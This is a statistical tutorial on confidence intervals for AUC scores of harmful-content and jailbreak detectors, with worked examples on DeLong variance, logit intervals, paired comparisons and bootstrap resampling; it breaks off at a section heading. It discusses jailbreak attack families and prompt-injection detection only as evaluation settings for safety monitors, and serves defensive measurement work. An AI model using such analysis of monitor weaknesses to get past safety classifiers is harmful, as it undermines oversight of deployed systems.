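# Confidence intervals for AUC scores of harmful-content and jailbreak detectors under distribution shift

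## What an AUC measures and what its confidence interval claims

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models often run a safety classifier alongside the model to catch dangerous requests and answers. The classifier takes a text as input and returns a score, a number that should be higher for harmful text than for benign text. The text may be a prompt, which the user sends, or a response, which the model writes. Some safety classifiers target harmful content in general, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others target jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse.

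Researchers commonly summarise the quality of a harmful-content or jailbreak detector with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, also written AUROC). They estimate it from a test set of labelled texts, and a different test set would give a somewhat different estimate. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. How much uncertainty the interval captures depends on where the test texts came from and whether they resemble the texts the detector will classify in use.

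### From scores to a curve

Almost any computation can supply the score. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier. The probe takes the numbers that the language model computes internally at each point in a text, multiplies each by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This number estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful.

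To turn scores into decisions, the operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that do. Together, these rates are the classifier's operating point. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in the usual way in *Beyond AUROC*, a study of jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal state. They scored a collection of benign prompts and took the value that only 5% of them exceeded, or 1% for a stricter setting. Cunningham and colleagues tuned some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which amounts to an FPR of about 0.1% if nearly all of those conversations are harmless.

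Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest.

Nine prompts are enough to draw a ROC curve. Suppose four harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and five benign prompts score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens as the threshold drops past one prompt at a time.

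| Score of the newly flagged prompt | Label | TPR | FPR | Area added under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | harmful | 2/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | harmful | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | benign | 3/4 | 1/5 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | benign | 3/4 | 2/5 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | harmful | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | benign | 4/4 | 3/5 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | benign | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | benign | 4/4 | 5/5 | 0.20 |

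Each harmful prompt moves the curve up and adds no area, while each benign prompt moves it right by one fifth and adds a strip of that width under the curve. The areas of these strips sum to 0.90, which is the AUC.

### The area as a share of pairs

Each strip's height is the TPR when the threshold reaches that benign prompt, which is the share of harmful prompts scoring above it. Adding the strips therefore averages this share over the benign prompts. That average equals the share of all harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 score above all five benign prompts, which gives 15 correctly ordered pairs. The one at 0.4 scores above three benign prompts and below those at 0.6 and 0.5, which adds 3 more. So 18 of the 20 pairs are in the right order, which again gives 0.90.

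If a harmful and a benign prompt have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve rises diagonally. The area below the diagonal is half of the rectangle around it, so a tied pair counts one half. For a whole population of texts, the definition becomes

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

where S₁ is the score of a randomly drawn harmful item and S₀ the score of a randomly drawn benign one. A classifier that scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful item above every benign item has an AUC of 1.

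Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this interpretation of the area to radiology and stressed that it needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. A smooth curve fitted by assuming bell-shaped distributions gave a higher area, 0.911, because a five-point scale produces many ties that a finer scale would have broken. The same would happen with a safety classifier that grades prompts from 1 to 5.

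The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all nine scores in the example would change every threshold but leave the AUC at 0.90. The AUC is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, including many that no operator would tolerate.

### What 95% refers to

The AUC of 0.90 describes nine prompts. We usually want the AUC in the target population, meaning the prompts we want to draw conclusions about, such as next month's traffic. The two can differ greatly, because changing even one of the nine prompts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the harmful prompt at 0.4 were replaced with another harmful prompt from the same population, and the other eight stayed the same. If the new prompt scored below every benign prompt, the AUC would be 15/20, or 0.75. If it scored above all of them, the AUC would be 1.

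A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a test set by a procedure meant to have 95% coverage. Coverage is the share of ranges that would contain the true AUC if we repeatedly drew test sets from the target population, scored each with the same classifier and applied the same procedure. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the methods of the European Food Safety Authority, likewise defines the probability in terms of hypothetical repetitions of the study. Any single computed range either contains the true AUC or does not. Many people mistake 95% for the chance that the true value lies inside a particular range, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misreadings of confidence intervals even among people with long experience and substantial education.

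A "repetition" of an evaluation can hold different things fixed. A benchmark builder may fix the test set at 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, so that every repetition has the same split. If someone instead samples 200 conversations from live traffic, only the total is fixed and the split varies. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) point out in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics* that most published intervals assume a fixed split, and they derive intervals for a random one. In their simulations with 2,000 test items, the new intervals were almost as long as those from DeLong's method, the common one based on the variance of the AUC (0.0412 against 0.0414 in one setting). The distinction therefore matters little for large test sets.

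Other assumptions matter much more. The usual promise of 95% rests on three conditions.

The test set must contain enough harmful prompts and enough benign ones, because most confidence interval procedures rely on approximations that become accurate only as both classes grow. Ten thousand benign prompts cannot make up for having only a handful of harmful ones. Safety test sets can have too few harmful prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve attack families (sets of jailbreak prompts made by one method) and had only 19 prompts for one of them.

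The items must also be independent, so that each one adds new information about the classifier. Jailbreak test sets break this condition because their makers rewrite a small set of requests in many ways. For example, the 6,406 jailbreak items in *BELLS-O (2026)* come from 720 base prompts. Hanley and McNeil note that the pairs of items used to compute an AUC are not all independent either. Two pairs that share an item are related, but the standard error formula allows for this dependence between pairs.

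Finally, the items must come from the target population. Safety researchers frequently draw benign prompts from tidy instruction collections instead of real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of the benign prompts in one such collection, and it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' benign prompts, depending on the language model. When someone assembles a benchmark by hand, it is hard to say which population the items represent. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their intervals reflect the limited number of prompts within the attack families they observed, and do not measure how a detector would do against new kinds of jailbreak.

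### Three quantities an interval may be for

Even if all three conditions hold, it must still be clear which AUC the interval refers to, and published results can be read in at least three ways.

The narrowest target for a confidence interval is the AUC of a fixed classifier on the population that supplied the test set. Each imagined repetition of the evaluation draws new test items but keeps the classifier's weights the same. Standard procedures estimate intervals for this AUC, which is the right quantity for a company that wants to know how well its current classifier performs on its current traffic.

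A researcher who proposes a new training method wants to know how well the same training recipe would do if someone reran it on new data, including a new training set. *Machine Learning Assessment (2019)*, a work on classifiers in cybersecurity, distinguishes the AUC of a classifier given its own training set from the mean AUC over many training sets. Kampf and colleagues showed that an interval designed for one target can miss another too often. They simulated logistic regression, a standard method that scores items by a weighted sum of their features, with 100 features, 800 training items and 200 test items. DeLong's 95% interval contained the AUC of the fitted model in 94.6% of runs. They measured the algorithm's quality by the AUC that the model would have with its true weights, and the same interval contained that value in only 68.4% of runs. The cause is bias, not a lack of test data.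 The fitted models had an average AUC of 0.682, while the true weights gave 0.74, and an interval about 0.15 long centred on the lower value often fails to reach the higher one. With ten times as much data, the interval contained the true-weights AUC in 90.4% of runs.

Because this target is an idealised optimum rather than an average over reruns, the 68.4% does not carry over directly to a safety classifier retrained on fresh prompts. For neural networks, it is not obvious what the target should be. Kampf and colleagues observe that such methods have no probability model to supply true weights, and suggest defining the algorithm's AUC as an average over many independent realisations or as a large-sample limit.

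Reruns of a real detector suggest that the difference matters in practice. The jailbreak detector MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and its random seed determines the bank, the sample of attack prompts and a randomised part of the scoring. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the released evaluation with about 50 seeds on each of four language models. The seeds in the released configuration had the highest mean AUC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about why. But an interval computed from the released run alone would be centred on an unusually good run, and a reader could not tell that from its width.

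The remaining possibility is the AUC of this classifier on another population. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, froze a harmfulness score after training and measured an AUC of 0.985 on the test portion of its own dataset. The AUC was 0.936 on plain requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and 0.803 after they wrapped those requests in jailbreak text. More test items from the original dataset would have narrowed the interval around 0.985 but not moved it toward the other two values.

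Published intervals do not always fit one of these headings. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.997 for linear probes trained to detect malicious prompts, measured on unseen prompts from the same sources as the training data. Fomin then left out each source in turn, trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the missing source. Pooling all 105,034 scores gave an AUC of 0.912, with a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.915. The drop is about twenty times the width of the interval. The 0.912 does not describe any single classifier, because a different probe scored each source, and many of the pairs used to calculate it compare a harmful prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another. The interval is narrow because there are many prompts, and it does not reflect how performance would vary on a new source. Accuracy varied widely across the left-out sources,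 from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the test set and that of the target population. Its effect on the AUC depends on how the two differ.

The simplest case is a change in class proportions. The share of harmful prompts differs between the test set and the target, but the distribution of prompts within each class is the same. The true AUC then does not change. If each benign prompt in the nine-prompt example appeared a hundred times, 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would still be 0.90. A test set that is half harmful can therefore estimate the AUC for traffic in which one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, if nothing else differs.

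Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the chance that a given input is harmful stays the same. Attackers cause this kind of shift when they move from one jailbreak method to another. For MTK on the language model Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUC of 0.985 against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, and 0.845 against one family of persuasive paraphrases, although the second figure rests on only 37 prompts. The overall AUC can fall just because harder prompts become more common, even if every prompt keeps the same label and score. A confidence interval for the new population is still possible in some circumstances, and *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift (2026)* derives one for the AUC, along with a standard error.

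The two kinds of shift overlap. If every prompt is unambiguously harmful or benign, a change in class proportions doesn't change any prompt's label, so it is also a covariate shift. Other changes are neither kind. For example, when a company revises its content policy, a prompt that was acceptable last month may be a violation today. The detector's scores stay the same, but the old labels no longer give the right AUC, so someone has to relabel the prompts.

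## Computing the interval from the variance of the AUC

An estimated AUC is an average over harmful-benign pairs. The usual 95% confidence interval for an average extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, and measures how much the estimate would typically vary over repeated test sets. The methods below calculate this variance by assuming that prompts are independent, so they underestimate it when a test set contains many rewritten copies of the same prompts.

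### Why the pairs are not independent

The nine-prompt test set has 20 pairs, 18 of them in the right order. If the pairs were independent, like 20 tosses of a biased coin, the variance of the AUC would be 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.0045 and the standard error 0.067. But the pairs are not independent, because each harmful prompt belongs to five pairs and each benign prompt to four. Both wrongly ordered pairs, for example, involve the harmful prompt that scores 0.4, so replacing that prompt would change both. The 20 pairs therefore carry less information than 20 independent draws.

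The mistake gets worse as the test set grows. For example, 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts make 250,000 pairs. For an AUC of 0.949, the coin-toss formula then gives a standard error of 0.00044, while a realistic figure is about 0.007, sixteen times as large.

The correct variance comes from counting how the pairs overlap. The variance of an average of 20 outcomes equals the average covariance over all 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of one pair with another or with itself. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero for independent ones. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) sorts the combinations by what the two pairs have in common. In the table, m is the number of harmful prompts, n the number of benign ones, A the true AUC and τ the probability that a harmful and a benign score tie.

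| Shared by the two pairs | Number of combinations | With m = 4, n = 5 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| both prompts | mn | 20 | A(1 − A) − τ/4 |
| the harmful prompt only | mn(n − 1) | 80 | σ_H² |
| the benign prompt only | mn(m − 1) | 60 | σ_B² |
| nothing | mn(m − 1)(n − 1) | 240 | 0 |

The terms σ_H² and σ_B² are the variances of the placement values of harmful and benign items. An item's placement value is the share of items in the other class that the detector ranks correctly against it. If two pairs share a harmful prompt whose placement value in the whole population is 0.6, each pair has a 60% chance of being in the right order. The two benign prompts are drawn independently, so the outcomes are related only through the shared prompt's placement value. Their covariance is therefore the variance of placement values across harmful prompts, σ_H².

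Multiplying each count by its covariance, adding up and dividing by (mn)² gives the exact variance of the estimate Â:

Var(Â) = [A(1 − A) − τ/4 + (n − 1)σ_H² + (m − 1)σ_B²] / (mn).

Van Dantzig derived the version without ties in 1951, and Bamber extended it to ties in 1975. In a large test set the formula reduces to

Var(Â) ≈ σ_H²/m + σ_B²/n,

the variance of the harmful placement values divided by their number, plus the same for the benign ones.

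Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, reaches the same result by writing the outcome of each pair as a sum of four terms: the true AUC, an amount for how easy the harmful prompt is, an amount for how easy the benign prompt is, and a remainder specific to that pair. Over the test set, the two middle terms become averages of m and n independent quantities. The central limit theorem makes these averages approximately normal, which justifies the factor 1.96. The remainder averages out faster because its contribution to the variance is inversely proportional to mn.

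### From placement values to a standard error

We do not know the population placement values, but we can estimate them from the test set. In the nine-prompt example, the harmful prompts have placement values 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, since the last one outscores only three of the five benign prompts. The two benign prompts with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 have placement value 0.75, since each scores below three of the four harmful prompts. The other three benign prompts score below all four and have placement value 1. Both sets of placement values average 0.90, which is the AUC.

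The rest is the textbook calculation for a sample variance:

- The harmful values 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 have squared deviations from 0.90 that sum to 0.12. Dividing by 4 − 1 gives a variance of 0.04, and dividing by the number of harmful prompts gives 0.0100.
- The benign values 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 have squared deviations that sum to 0.075. Dividing by 5 − 1 gives 0.01875, and dividing by the number of benign prompts gives 0.00375.

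The total variance is 0.01375, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.117, nearly twice the coin-toss figure. More than half of the variance comes from the single harmful prompt at 0.4.

Most software attributes this calculation to DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the Areas under Two or More Correlated Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. Statisticians also call it the Mann–Whitney interval, which Sen proposed in terms of ranks in the 1960s. Kampf and colleagues proved that the DeLong and Mann–Whitney intervals are identical when no scores tie, and they point out that an earlier comparison had treated them as different methods. The closely related jackknife recomputes the AUC with one item left out at a time. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) showed that the quantities the jackknife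 produces are directly linked to the placement values, and concluded that users could choose between the jackknife and DeLong's method by preference.

In small test sets DeLong's variance is too large on average. Test-set placement values are noisier than the population values they stand in for, because each rests on only a few items of the other class. Grendár's formulas for the expected sample variances imply that the excess equals the contribution of the pair-specific remainder. Brunner and Konietschke, and separately Grendár, give estimators without this bias that also allow for ties. For the nine prompts both yield 0.0100 instead of 0.01375. With 500 prompts in each class and an AUC near 0.95, the excess is about 0.2% of the variance, too little to matter. (Brunner and Konietschke call Sen's 1967 estimator unbiased, so they evidently mean a different formula from the one that Kampf and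 colleagues equate with DeLong's.)

When the test set is tiny, even an unbiased estimate of the variance is rough, so Grendár replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which he calculates with a rule he presents as a practical heuristic. For the nine prompts, the rule gives about 1.6 degrees of freedom and a multiplier above 4.3, so the interval would extend more than 0.43 on either side of 0.90.

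### Keeping the limits below 1

With DeLong's standard error, the plain interval for the nine prompts is 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.117, or 0.67 to 1.13, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Some programs hide this problem. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) reports that the statistics package SAS resets an upper limit above 1 to 1. The lower limit stays the same, but it is flawed too, because the interval is symmetric and an estimate of a high AUC can err further downward than upward. Hanley and McNeil simulated many ROC curves and found that the estimated areas were skewed toward 0.5, more so as the true area approached 1.

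A common remedy is to compute the interval on a different scale. The logit of an AUC is

logit(A) = ln(A / (1 − A)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that a pair is in the right order. It is 0 at an AUC of 0.5 and grows without limit as the AUC approaches 1. We build a symmetric interval for the logit and convert its two ends back, and the results always lie between 0 and 1.

This requires a standard error for the logit, which the delta method supplies. Over a short distance a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so a small error in the AUC becomes an error in the logit that is larger by the slope of the curve. The slope of the logit at A is 1 / (A(1 − A)). For the nine prompts:

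1. The logit of 0.90 is ln 9 = 2.197.
2. The slope is 1/0.09 = 11.1, so the standard error on the logit scale is 0.117 × 11.1 = 1.303.
3. The interval on the logit scale is 2.197 ± 1.96 × 1.303, or −0.356 to 4.751.
4. Converting back with A = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) gives 0.41 to 0.99.

The new lower limit is below 0.5, so with only nine prompts we cannot rule out that the classifier does worse than chance. The plain interval had seemed to rule this out by a wide margin.

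Kampf and colleagues recommend the logit transformation. It visibly changes the interval for the detectors that researchers now report. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection in diffusion language models, reports AUCs above 0.98 for all its classifiers and 0.9970 for the combined detector on one model. Suppose someone measured an AUC of 0.997 on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, with a standard error of 0.0027. The plain interval would run from 0.992 to 1.002 and the logit interval from 0.982 to 0.9995. The plain interval would therefore allow for up to 0.8% of harmful-benign pairs being ranked in the wrong order, and the logit interval for up to 1.8%.

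Neither interval works when every harmful prompt outscores every benign one. All placement values are then 1, so their variance is 0, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Kampf and colleagues fitted a model with 648 features from electrocardiograms to a small sample of heart patients. Its AUC was 1 on the training data, with a DeLong interval from 1 to 1, but 0.378 on held-out patients. Testing on training data explains the difference in AUC, but the zero width came from the formula, and a small test set with perfect separation would produce the same interval. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), leaves the AUC out of its table of bootstrap intervals because these intervals are unreliable for values near 1. It instead reports the variation between training runs, which is a different quantity.

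### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Someone planning a test set has no scores yet and so no placement values. Hanley and McNeil wrote the variance in a form that helps here:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly drawn harmful items both score above one benign item, and Q₂ the probability that one harmful item scores above two benign items. Without ties this is the exact variance in different notation, since Q₁ − A² equals σ_B² and Q₂ − A² equals σ_H². The shortcut lies in assuming that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, which is densest at zero and thins out at a constant rate. Then both probabilities depend only on the AUC:

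Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Real scores may not follow an exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil compared the exponential standard errors with those implied by normal and gamma distributions and found little difference, with the exponential ones slightly larger for AUCs above 0.8. On their 109 brain scans, the standard error was 0.0307 with the exponential shortcut, 0.032 with no assumption about the distributions, and 0.0296 with a fitted pair of normal curves.

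For a detector with an expected AUC of 0.85, the formula gives a standard error of 0.044 with 40 items in each class and 0.036 with 60. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many items.

Safety test sets are often unbalanced. For example, one attack family in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues has 19 prompts. With an AUC of 0.949 and 500 benign prompts, the standard error is 0.035 for 19 harmful prompts and 0.007 for 500. With 19 harmful prompts, the standard error stays at 0.035 even if the number of benign prompts is unlimited, because the term σ_H²/19 remains.

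The variance of an estimated AUC is also never more than A(1 − A) divided by the size of the smaller class. If each of the 19 harmful prompts is matched with a different benign prompt, the 19 pairs have no prompts in common, so they are independent. The fraction of pairs in the right order then has a variance of at most A(1 − A)/19. The estimated AUC is the average of that fraction over all possible matchings, and averaging cannot raise the variance. Birnbaum and Klose published this inequality in 1957, and Brunner and Konietschke prove a counterpart for their estimator.

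The exponential assumption matters more in unbalanced test sets than in balanced ones. At an AUC of 0.949, it implies that harmful scores spread almost 19 times as widely as benign scores, and that harmful placement values have ten times the variance of benign ones. Only the sum of these two variances matters when the classes are equal in size, but with 19 harmful prompts the variance of the AUC depends almost entirely on the harmful one. Newcombe proposed a version that treats the classes alike by replacing both class sizes in the numerator with their average. *Confidence Intervals for the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) presents it beside the older formulas. Kottas and colleagues proposed a variance that needs only the AUC and the total number of items N, A(1 − A) / (0.75N − 1), which they took from Bamber's upper limit for classes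 of equal size. The table applies these formulas to an AUC of 0.949.

| Source of the standard error | 19 harmful, 500 benign | 500 harmful, 500 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Hanley–McNeil, exponential scores | 0.035 | 0.0072 |
| Newcombe's version | 0.027 | 0.0072 |
| Normal scores with equal spread | 0.023 | 0.0063 |
| Kottas and colleagues, total size only | 0.011 | 0.0080 |
| Upper limit for any distribution | 0.050 | 0.0098 |

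For balanced classes the four estimates are close, and the formula by Kottas and colleagues is useful for computing a rough interval for a published AUC when the scores are unavailable. For the imbalanced test set, its standard error is less than half that of any other estimate, because it assumes that half of the 519 prompts are harmful. When the scores are available, the standard error can be computed from the placement values without any of these assumptions.

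Hanley and McNeil also give a rule for when a symmetric interval is acceptable. They calculate the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision, A(1 − A)/SE², and multiply it by 1 − A to get the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. If that number is below about 5, the skew is too strong for a symmetric interval. The balanced test set in the table is equivalent to 932 independent pairs, with about 48 in the wrong order. The imbalanced test set is equivalent to only 39 pairs, with 2 in the wrong order, so a symmetric interval is a poor choice for it.

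### How many prompts a chosen width requires

To plan a test set, we choose the half-width w of the 95% interval, meaning the distance from the estimate to either limit, and solve for the number of prompts. With n prompts in each class, the formula reduces to approximately

n ≈ (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²) × (1.96 / w)².

The table shows the number of prompts needed in each class under the exponential assumption, including the small term that the approximation drops.

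| Expected AUC | w = 0.05 | w = 0.02 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 151 | 940 | 3,757 |
| 0.90 | 79 | 489 | 1,953 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 245 | 977 |

Better detectors appear to need fewer prompts for a given interval width, but the same width is also less informative for them. An error of 0.02 is minor at an AUC of 0.80, but at 0.98 it is the whole distance to a perfect score. For an AUC of 0.99 and a half-width of 0.01, the formula gives 194 prompts per class, and this test set would fail Hanley and McNeil's rule, with fewer than four equivalent pairs in the wrong order. For detectors this good, it makes more sense to choose a width on the logit scale.

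When harmful prompts are scarce, we can fix their number m and solve for the number of benign prompts:

n ≈ σ_B² / ((w/1.96)² − σ_H²/m).

If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of benign prompts can achieve the target half-width. For an AUC of 0.949 and a half-width of 0.02, this happens with 226 or fewer harmful prompts under the exponential assumption, and with 95 or fewer if the scores are normal with equal spread. The gap between 95 and 226 is a good reason to run a small pilot first and use the variances of its placement values in the formula.

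These calculations assume fixed class sizes, but planners who sample live traffic cannot fix them. The interval that Kampf and colleagues derived for random class sizes treats the count of correctly ordered pairs and the two class counts as three random quantities, and applies the delta method to their ratio. The correction for random class sizes is small because the estimate is centred on the true AUC for any split that includes both classes, so the split affects only how precise each test set is. If samples of 200 conversations contain 20 harmful ones on average, the harmful part of the variance is on average about 5% larger than with exactly 20, which adds about 2% to the standard error. In simulations with only 20 items in total, Kampf and colleagues' intervals were less than half as long as DeLong's and contained the true AUC far less often. DeLong's formula with the observed counts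 is therefore safer for small samples.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

Evaluators often want to know whether one classifier is better than another, and usually they run both on the same test set. The two AUCs then rise and fall together, because a test set that happens to contain hard prompts lowers both. The variance of the difference is

Var(Â₁ − Â₂) = V₁ + V₂ − 2C,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two AUCs and C is their covariance. DeLong and colleagues developed their method for exactly this purpose. The covariance has the same structure as the variance: take the covariance between the two classifiers' placement values over the harmful prompts, divide by m, and add the corresponding term for the benign prompts. It is quicker to subtract one classifier's placement values from the other's, prompt by prompt, and apply the variance formula to the differences.

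Suppose a second classifier makes the same two errors on the nine prompts and also scores the hardest harmful prompt below a third benign prompt. Its AUC is 17/20, or 0.85.

| Prompts, by the first classifier's score | Label | Placement value, first | Placement value, second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | harmful | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.5 | benign | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
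| 0.3 | benign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | benign | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences for the harmful prompts have a variance of 0.01, which contributes 0.01/4 = 0.0025 to the variance of the AUC difference. Those for the benign prompts have a variance of 0.0125, which contributes 0.0125/5 = 0.0025. The standard error of the AUC difference is therefore √0.005 = 0.071, and the interval for the difference of 0.05 runs from −0.09 to 0.19. If we had ignored the pairing and added the two separate AUC variances, 0.01375 and 0.02625, the standard error would have been 0.200, almost three times as large. According to *Comparison of ROC Curves*, in the documentation of the statistics program MedCalc, cases that are hard for both tests create a positive correlation, and ignoring it makes the comparison too cautious.

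Pairing can therefore greatly reduce the labelling needed. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study with separate test sets for the two classifiers would need 176 items in each class for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 with a one-sided 5% test. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gives a table for converting the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between the two areas, assuming normal distributions. Emir, Can and colleagues used that approach for continuous scores in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (2026), with a baseline AUC of 0.80. Raising the correlation between the scores from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the required sample by 68%. Even at a correlation of 0.8, detecting an improvement of 0.02 took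 909 items per class, compared with 36 for an improvement of 0.10.

Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a common but wrong way to compare two AUCs, even for classifiers with separate test sets. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.0072, as in the balanced example. The two 95% intervals separate only when the AUCs differ by more than 1.96 × (0.0072 + 0.0072) = 0.028. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.0072, and a difference of 0.020 is enough for its 95% interval to exclude zero. If both classifiers scored the same prompts and their AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of 0.009 is enough. A true improvement of 0.012 could then be clear from the paired analysis even though the separate intervals overlap by more than half their length. Overlap therefore does not rule out a difference, although plain intervals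 that do not overlap always indicate one. Readers cannot do the paired calculation from two published intervals alone, because the covariance depends on both classifiers' scores for each prompt.

The remedy is to publish an interval for the difference itself. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) does this for attacks on text classifiers. The study chose a warning score using four families of attack, then compared it on a fifth with a fixed rule that treats low confidence as the warning sign. For each case where the two differed, it reports both AUCs on the same held-out calls and a 95% interval for the difference. The chosen score was never clearly better than the fixed rule. The study computed the intervals over articles rather than single calls, because several calls can concern the same article and the placement-value formula would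 treat them as independent.

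## Bootstrap intervals

Bradley Efron's bootstrap replaces the variance formula with simulation. We treat the test set as the population, draw many new test sets from it and see how much the AUC varies. For the full AUC, the result is often close to the formula's. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) presented *pROC*, a widely used ROC package for the statistics language R, and found that the bootstrap and DeLong's method agreed closely when comparing AUCs. The package uses DeLong's formula for the interval around a full AUC and the bootstrap for quantities the formula cannot handle, such as the area under part of the curve. The bootstrap also shows the shape of the AUC's sampling distribution, which a standard error does not.

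### The algorithm

For a test set of m harmful and n benign prompts:

1. Draw m prompts at random from the harmful ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw n prompts from the benign ones in the same way.
3. Compute the AUC of this resample from the scores the prompts already have. The classifier does not need to run again.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 10,000.
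5. Sort the resampled AUCs and read off an interval. The simplest choice runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

In the nine-prompt test set, the only errors are that the harmful prompt scored 0.4 ranks below the benign prompts scored 0.6 and 0.5. If a resample contains that harmful prompt k times and those two benign prompts j times in total, kj of its 20 pairs are in the wrong order and its AUC is 1 − kj/20. For example, a resample with harmful scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and benign scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 has k = 2 and j = 3, so its AUC is 0.70.

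There are 4⁴ × 5⁵ = 800,000 equally likely ways to draw such a resample, few enough to work out the whole distribution without simulation.

| AUC of the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% |
| 0.95 | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | 20.0% |
| 0.85 | 10.9% |
| 0.80 | 10.6% |
| 0.70 or 0.75 | 6.9% |
| 0.60 | 1.8% |
| below 0.60 | 1.8% |

The same resamples can also give a band around the ROC curve. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) computes a curve from each resample, interpolates it onto a fixed grid of FPRs and takes the two percentiles of the TPR at each grid point. Such a band is meant to have 95% coverage at each FPR separately, not for the entire curve.

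### Resampling within classes or across the whole set

The algorithm above is stratified, so every resample has the same number of harmful prompts and the same number of benign prompts as the original test set. This imitates building a benchmark with a fixed split. The unstratified version draws m + n prompts from the whole test set regardless of label, which imitates sampling live traffic.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, generally recommends resampling the way the data were drawn. When comparing two groups, however, he keeps their sizes fixed even if the original sampling could have produced others, because the sizes are known and affect the precision of this particular estimate. Robin and colleagues also stratify by default, which fixes the group sizes, and let users switch this off.

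The choice between stratified and unstratified resampling matters most when one class is small. With 19 harmful and 500 benign prompts, the number of harmful prompts in an unstratified resample has a standard deviation of about 4, so some resamples contain 11 and others 27. In the nine-prompt test set, 0.6% of unstratified resamples contain only one class. AUC is undefined for these resamples, so software has to discard or redraw them.

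### Four ways to read off an interval

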